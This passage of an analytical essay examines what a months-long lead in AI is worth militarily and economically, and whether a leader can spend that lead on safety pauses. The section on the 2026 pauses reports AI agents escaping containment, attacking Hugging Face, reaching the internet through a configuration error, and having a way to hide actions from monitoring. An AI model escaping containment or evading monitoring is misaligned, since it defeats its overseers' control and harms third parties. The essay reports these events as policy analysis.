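- gaining such superiority in conventional or cyber warfare that rivals cannot resist
- outgrowing every rival economy, until the leader produces nearly everything

Conventional or cyber superiority alone probably isn't enough for dominance, because a nuclear power that is losing badly can still threaten to use its weapons. The military case for dominance therefore depends mostly on how AI affects nuclear forces.

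### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the value of a short lead in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than the smartest people, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

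Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

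If AI research accelerates very rapidly, he finds it "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, even before the leading side had deployed them widely. He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

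If military technology advanced by a century in a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would give the 20-to-30-year advantage in the Gulf War comparison. For a seven-month lead to give the same advantage, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as normal.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building its equipment and training people to use it. The war is good evidence of what a technological advantage can do once an army has fielded it, but the lead Aschenbrenner describes is in AI systems, so he has to assume that weapons follow quickly.

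### A rival only slightly behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would bring dominance. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to expect that an AI at some level will dominate any AI below it. But if progress is continuous, an AI at level 30 might give its owner dominance over a rival at level 15 and very little over a rival at level 29.

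In most of Aschenbrenner's examples, a side with superintelligence faces forces without it. A follower seven months behind would have AI of its own, and could use it to find flaws in its own networks, hide its launchers and design countermeasures. Unless research speeds up a great deal, the gap between its AI and the leader's would be much smaller than the gap between level 15 and level 30.

Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, a country still needs large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can help build them.

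In January 2026 RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which likewise concludes that AI will tend to favour mass. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*, its example has 950 cheap drones beating a smaller number of better ones. The account mentions a model from the First World War, apparently Lanchester's square law, in which

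fighting strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)².

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with three times as many drones wins unless the other side's drones are more than nine times as good. Doubling the quality of every drone offsets a rival's advantage in numbers only up to 41 percent. The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy drone, so it exaggerates the value of numbers when only a few can fight at a time. Even so, a country hoping to win with better software would have trouble against a rival that can build many more drones. Aschenbrenner himself says that if China can do one thing better than the United States, it is building things.

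The follower can also stop the gap from growing by stealing the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, and think it very unlikely that a few months' work could raise it enough to stop a determined state. A threatened rival might also resort to sabotage.

They don't rule out a decisive advantage, because the research feedback loop might quickly create a large lead. They call this an open question.

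The case for racing depends on how much a lead is worth. In one illustration, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing. Including the catastrophic risks of a race lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but racing still beats being left behind. If winning brought less than dominance, however, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to below 3. A country that expected its rival to hold back would then do better by holding back too.

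### The fielding delay

An AI model is of no military use until somebody has put it into a weapon or a headquarters, tested it and trained people to use it. The time this takes is the fielding delay. The period in which the leader has a capability in service and the follower doesn't is

leader's window = lead + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Suppose the lead is seven months, the leader takes 36 months to field a new weapon and the follower takes 24. The window is 7 + 24 − 36 = −5 months, so the follower fields the weapon five months before the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used the same test for a single winner, but with the times needed to prepare an attack and a defence instead of fielding times.

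Each month the leader cuts from its own fielding time widens its window as much as an extra month of lead. Cutting fielding time from 36 months to 24 would widen the window as much as extending the lead from seven months to 19.

The times in this example are invented, but American delays can be much longer. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in July 2026 that major American weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route that is supposed to take five years, but some programmes entered it with technology that wasn't ready. Adding AI to an existing drone should be quicker than developing a new aircraft.

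A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Its author thinks China has the advantage in fielding AI because Beijing can fold civilian AI companies directly into military programmes. But the article gives no fielding times for China, so an estimate of 24 months for China remains a guess. Outsiders hear far more about American delays than about Chinese ones.

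A company's lead doesn't automatically belong to its government. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. It then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's contract gives the military access only through the cloud, so the military cannot build the models into equipment that has to work offline.

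Aschenbrenner's best reply is that AI would shorten fielding times. If both sides' times halved, to 18 and 12 months, the window in the example would become one month in the leader's favour. If they fell to a quarter of their original length, it would be four months. The window approaches the full lead as fielding times approach zero.

Cyber operations are already close to that. A military can give its operators a new model within weeks. If both sides need a month to do this, a seven-month lead produces a seven-month window.

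| Capability | Leader's fielding time | Follower's fielding time | Window with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon, faster follower | 36 months | 24 months | −5 months |
| New weapon, equal delays | 36 months | 36 months | 7 months |
| New weapon on the Pentagon's five-year route | 60 months | 24 months | −29 months |
| Hacking tool | 1 month | 1 month | 7 months |

The leader's cyber advantage ends early if its companies sell the model to everyone, because the follower can then use it too. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. An attacker may need months to get into a well-guarded network, however good its tools are.

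### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might defeat it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry orders to use them, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight.

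Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up steel hulls, and radar satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. But a navy can jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and keep its boats near home, as Russia and China generally do. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

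Temporary windows of advantage did occur during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and recognising trucks in satellite images is the kind of task machine learning does well. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But the defender can counter this cheaply and without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster.

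Missile defence has to track missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

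He is least sure about command systems, because nobody outside government knows how vulnerable they are to AI-assisted hacking. The American system has over 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Even cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, to be opened if the country appears to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

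An attacker has to succeed against all these forces at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. Raising that to 99 percent would require a 99.99 percent chance against each launcher. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could leave the attacker open to severe retaliation. Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real targets.

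### The argument that deterrence could fail

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is out of reach today more because of cost than physics. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading AI power could then afford enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, enough underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make the leading power more willing to launch one.

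Pimpale's cost figures come from two American rocket companies, where research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, the remaining 31 to 51 percent, which goes to production, would limit the fall in total costs to two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there, since satellite parts with a few thousand dollars' worth of components can sell for over $100,000. But technicians and raw materials still cost money.

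His missile defence example also requires more than a tenfold saving. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and says that building interceptors becomes rational once they cost $100,000, which is a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

Timing is a bigger problem for a leader that is only months ahead. A follower seven months behind gets its own automated engineers seven months later, and its costs start falling too. The leader would have to build most of its satellites and interceptors before then, in full view. Pimpale doesn't say how long a lead his scenario needs, but it seems to need several years, or a follower that cannot catch up.

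Winter-Levy points to a faster and less visible route, in which a country uses AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. Rivals might not know that it had suddenly become much better at finding their launchers. A short lead seems most dangerous here, because this route needs little new hardware and gives the follower no warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan warns that AI that reliably located submarines could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That could happen well before anyone could destroy all the submarines.

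AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI will be a "fog of war machine" that preserves deterrence by making deception more effective. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Geist's and Pimpale's, arguing that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

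How certain a government must be that a first strike would succeed is partly a political question. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons is nearly useless, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view might want AI for counterforce (attacks on a rival's nuclear weapons) even if it had no hope of destroying them all.

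Nuclear weapons also limit what a much stronger country can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital. Even during its four years as the only country with the atomic bomb, the United States didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. This was partly because it had few bombs at first, but American leaders also feared another war and doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked attack.

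On present evidence, a seven-month lead at roughly today's pace of AI progress would not let the leader defeat the nuclear forces of Russia or China. This is less clear if AI improves much faster than governments can respond, but even then, trying would be dangerous for the leader. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that either deterrence survives and the winner of the AGI race does not rule the world, or deterrence fails and everyone is in danger.

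### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could in principle become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until other economies hardly mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether one country could end up with over 99 percent of world output, setting aside whether rivals would use force to prevent it. Sytsma, at RAND, instead modeled when economic feedback would widen a lead.

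Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, so growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly size drives growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a bigger economy grows faster.

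Suppose two economies that don't trade have 60 and 40 percent of world output, and the larger one starts out growing at 20 percent a year. Its share rises to 78 percent after four years and 98 percent shortly before the five-year mark, when the growth equation breaks down because its output becomes infinite.

Trade weakens the argument, because the rest of the world can combine and grow as one economy. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. America and its allies together already have more than half, but the United States alone has about a quarter, so the rest of the world could outgrow it. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, so Forethought presumably means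 the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept that cost if growth were fast enough to recover it quickly, or might separate from its trading partners gradually.

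The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An AI developed in California might teach a German manufacturer to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian countries.

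The lead time needed depends on how fast the economy doubles. If both economies follow the same path, the leader's is 2^(L/d) times as large, where L is the lead and d is the economy's doubling time. This is the same formula as for task length. To have 99 percent of their combined output, the leader has to be 6.6 doublings ahead.

| Time for the economy to double | Size advantage from a 7-month lead | Lead needed for 99 percent |
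|---|---|---|
| 30 years, roughly the recent rate | 1.01 times | 199 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 128 times | 6.6 months |

Forethought estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year soon after AGI, although it now thinks a software intelligence explosion could speed this up. If capital doubles yearly, a seven-month lead is valuable but far too short to give a project dominance.

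Other forecasts are much more modest. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Seven months of that extra growth would make the leader about 2 percent richer than otherwise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, which they thought could greatly increase growth.

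A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* took a bolder view. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a big enough head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe"), provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it, because spying would not speed up along with research. That would help a leader guard its software, but the leader would still have to build the factories.

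Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with most of the world's industry might claim most of the rest. Forethought admits it is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system.

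### Matching lead lengths to advantages

The figures below are rough judgements. They assume that the follower has the resources to keep developing its own AI.

| Lead | Advantage it could plausibly support | What else the leader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | A brief edge in hacking and in finding software flaws | Operators who adopt new models within weeks, and tight control over who else can use them |
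| 4 to 9 months | A cyber advantage lasting several months, and better analysis of existing intelligence | For new weapons, a fielding time no more than a few months longer than the follower's |
| 1 to 2 years | AI-equipped weapons in service before the follower's | Fast procurement and production in large numbers |
| 2 to 3 years | Conventional superiority like that of the Gulf War | Military technology advancing about ten times as fast as normal, and weapons built at the same speed |
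| More than 3 years | A serious threat to a rival's nuclear forces | Very cheap hardware, a rival that fails to respond, and leaders willing to gamble on a first strike |
| About 7 years | Outgrowing the rest of the world | An economy that doubles every year, more than half of world output, and little copying |

Much faster progress could shorten the leads in the lower rows to months, but only if factories and armed forces sped up along with AI research. If AI research became five times faster while factories kept to today's pace, a cyber lead would become much more valuable, while the value of a missile defence lead would rise much less.

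The present American lead falls in the second row. It may also give Washington some bargaining power. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that serious talks with China about AI were possible because the United States was ahead.

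## Deciding whether to spend a lead on safety

A leading project can delay its progress by up to the length of its lead before its nearest rival overtakes it. It could use the time to test its models, find out why they misbehave and secure the computers they run on. The leader probably can't win lasting dominance over a nuclear power with a seven-month lead, so it gives up less than it might seem to by spending those months on safety.

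### How long a pause the lead allows

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but the lag has ranged from four months to 14. If the true lead is four months and the leader pauses for seven, it will be behind for the last three months of the pause. A leader that must not fall behind should therefore plan to pause for less than four months.

The low end sets the limit because one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A leader that stops too briefly can stop again. A leader that stops for too long loses first place, and with it much of its influence over how the next systems get built. Another month of pausing is worthwhile as long as

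value of a month's safety work > chance that the lead runs out that month × cost of falling behind.

The leader's chance of losing its place is close to zero for the first four months. If the lead is equally likely to be any length from 4 to 14 months, a leader that is still ahead has a 10 percent chance of losing its place in the fifth month and a 20 percent chance in the tenth. A leader that thought the safety work was vital could reasonably continue past four months, but it would risk losing its lead.

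A company has much less time to spend on safety if a domestic rival is close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been about seven weeks apart. If the leader paused alone for four months, it would lose first place after about seven weeks and be behind for the remaining ten. The United States would still be ahead of China, so a four-month pause is feasible for the country, but only if all its leading companies take part.

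A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it keeps working at a fraction f of its normal pace, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months. A four-month lead lasts eight months at half pace and 16 months at three-quarters pace. Using up the lead delays the leader's progress by four months whether it stops or slows down, but slowing down gives safety researchers newer models to study.

The follower may slow down too. If a fifth of its progress comes from copying the leader's latest models, its pace falls to 80 percent of what it was once the leader stops releasing them, and a four-month lead lasts five months.

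### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how careful a leader would choose to be if its rivals could catch up by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

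Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety level s, the weaker one can beat it only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the weaker team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team holds back as long as

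s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is larger than e. With total enmity (e = 1) and a small lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a large lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent with the small lead and to zero with the large one.

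When enmity (e) is total, the leader gives up exactly its lead, which matches the simple rule about pauses. When e is 0.5, the leader can give up twice its lead, because the weaker team also keeps some precautions.

In this race, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as gaining one unit of capability, so an analyst can treat Δ as the lead divided by the time that total safety would take. If total safety would take 14 months and enmity is total, a seven-month lead gives a safety level of 0.5 and a seven-week lead gives about 0.12. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its percentages are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

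The next table averages over all the capabilities that the teams might draw when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so do more teams, with one exception that Armstrong and colleagues found. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. Adding teams can therefore lower the risk when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. For example, if μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) is 6 and e (enmity) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

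The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is because teams that know they are nearly level skimp most on safety. Whether it is better for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on μ.

### What later models change

A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests a reason for companies not to hide their progress from one another, even if knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

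The two models probably disagree because the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't react to one another. If firms adjust their speed as they go, a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival has slowed down too. Real companies adjust constantly, so the newer result seems the better guide to a joint slowdown.

It also matters whether rivals learn about capabilities or about precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which teams that skip precautions work faster but earn nothing in any round in which they are caught. Suppose two teams divide a market worth 10 per round in proportion to their speed, precautions cost 1, and skipping them doubles a team's speed. If both take precautions, each earns 4. A team that skips them while its rival does not earns 6.7 if it isn't caught, so skipping them no longer raises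 its expected earnings once the chance of getting caught reaches 40 percent. A prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

Teams can also gain a lot by trusting each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to calculate each team's expected payoff. With two teams, total enmity, μ = 1 and public capabilities, the average safety level is 1/3 and each team has an even chance of winning, so each expects 1/6. If both could commit to total safety, each would expect 1/2, three times as much. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extreme profits, would make losing less bad, which the model represents as lower enmity (e).

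A larger lead may make the follower more reckless. The 2013 model leaves this out because its weaker team never wins when capabilities are public. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The finding supports the worry that a follower cut off from chips will rush, although the players were not running companies or countries. A lead can therefore make the leader safer but the follower more dangerous, and the follower's system can still do harm if it arrives second.

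### Plans that depend on the lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) by how much time and political support they need. Plan A allows ten years, which would require strong international cooperation. Plan B relies on the American government to secure one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and little support.

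Plan C requires a lead of at least two months. The American lead over China would be long enough if a single company held it, but a company seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival falls slightly short.

Anthropic's company policy includes a condition about its lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an earlier, simpler commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

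The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy gives no number for "significant". Anthropic separately promises that if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will match those measures and delay its own work until it does.

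A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. As of September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. But in November METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI.

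That estimate covers a narrower set of skills than the policy does, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The other half of the condition, clear evidence that no competitor is close, may be harder to meet. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely ever to have such evidence. The commitment to pause may therefore never apply, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

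In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

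A year or two is longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei himself says is usually six to 12 months at most. A company that took an extra year alone would fall behind its domestic rivals in the first few months, and a country that did so would probably fall behind China before the year was over. His plan therefore has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, then companies in democracies agree on a slower pace, and finally governments try to get China to join.

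According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he supports chip controls and other measures that Anthropic hopes will extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. That would be just about enough for the extra year or two, but the United States would have used up nearly all of its lead by the end.

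### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. One pause followed a test in July, when about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and slowed other development. Axios reported in August that the pause in reinforcement learning had lasted two weeks.

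In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI spent those 11 days having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. These let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). So a short pause can produce specific fixes when the problem is containment.

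Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

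On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, but it doesn't use up the lead the way a training pause does, because the developer still has the model and its rivals can't distil it.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei told reporters that no particular incident had prompted this. He called six weeks "substantial" given how close American companies are to one another.

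No Chinese company caught up during OpenAI's pauses, and the best American models were still well ahead in late November. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by then, but the leader often changes within weeks, so this doesn't show that the pauses hurt OpenAI. Eleven days is about 5 percent of a seven-month lead, and estimates of the lead are uncertain by months, so nobody could detect the effect in benchmark scores. It is too early to judge Anthropic's delay.

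A pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause using a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. The median delay was only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most progress continues because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the pause. If he is right, the pause uses up almost none of Anthropic's lead but also gains almost no time before dangerous systems arrive. It could still give the security team six useful weeks.

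Lifland expects more from "waiting periods", during which a company can't use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. Lifland's median estimates assume that companies keep following the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

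| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates have wide error ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the table shows which measures a company could take alone without losing its lead. A company with a seven-week lead could keep observing the 14-day period and still be ahead. The longer period would use up its whole lead, so that period has to apply to every American frontier company. By the second milestone, the longer period would also have used up most or all of a four-month lead over China.

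### Promises to slow down later

A leader may sincerely plan to race now and slow down when its systems become dangerous, then fail to do it. Pausing means giving up more as that moment approaches. If AI makes research five times faster, a one-month pause gives up five months of progress at today's pace. The company will also be making more money than ever by then.

Anthropic's record supports this worry. It had promised to pause under certain conditions, and it withdrew the promise as those conditions came closer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by a staff member who pushed for the change, concedes that people could easily have read the promise as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The account also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers made no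 similar commitments.

Anthropic had a reason beyond convenience to change the rule. The old rule gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this incentive could lead to a misleading picture of the risk. But the new rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant and can escape the commitment by concluding that a rival is close.

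Smaller promises have also weakened. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in but says they haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out.

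OpenAI's September pause shows why outsiders need to see what a company is doing. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October. A rival that had slowed down in response could have stayed slow for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

A promise to slow down later is therefore worth little unless someone other than the leader can trigger the slowdown. Amodei now wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government power to block a model but doubts that tying the pace of development to safety assessments will work, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He would rather limit how much compute companies can use for AI research.

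### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The law is much less of an obstacle to a company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But the company's lead over domestic rivals, which is only weeks, limits how long it can pause.

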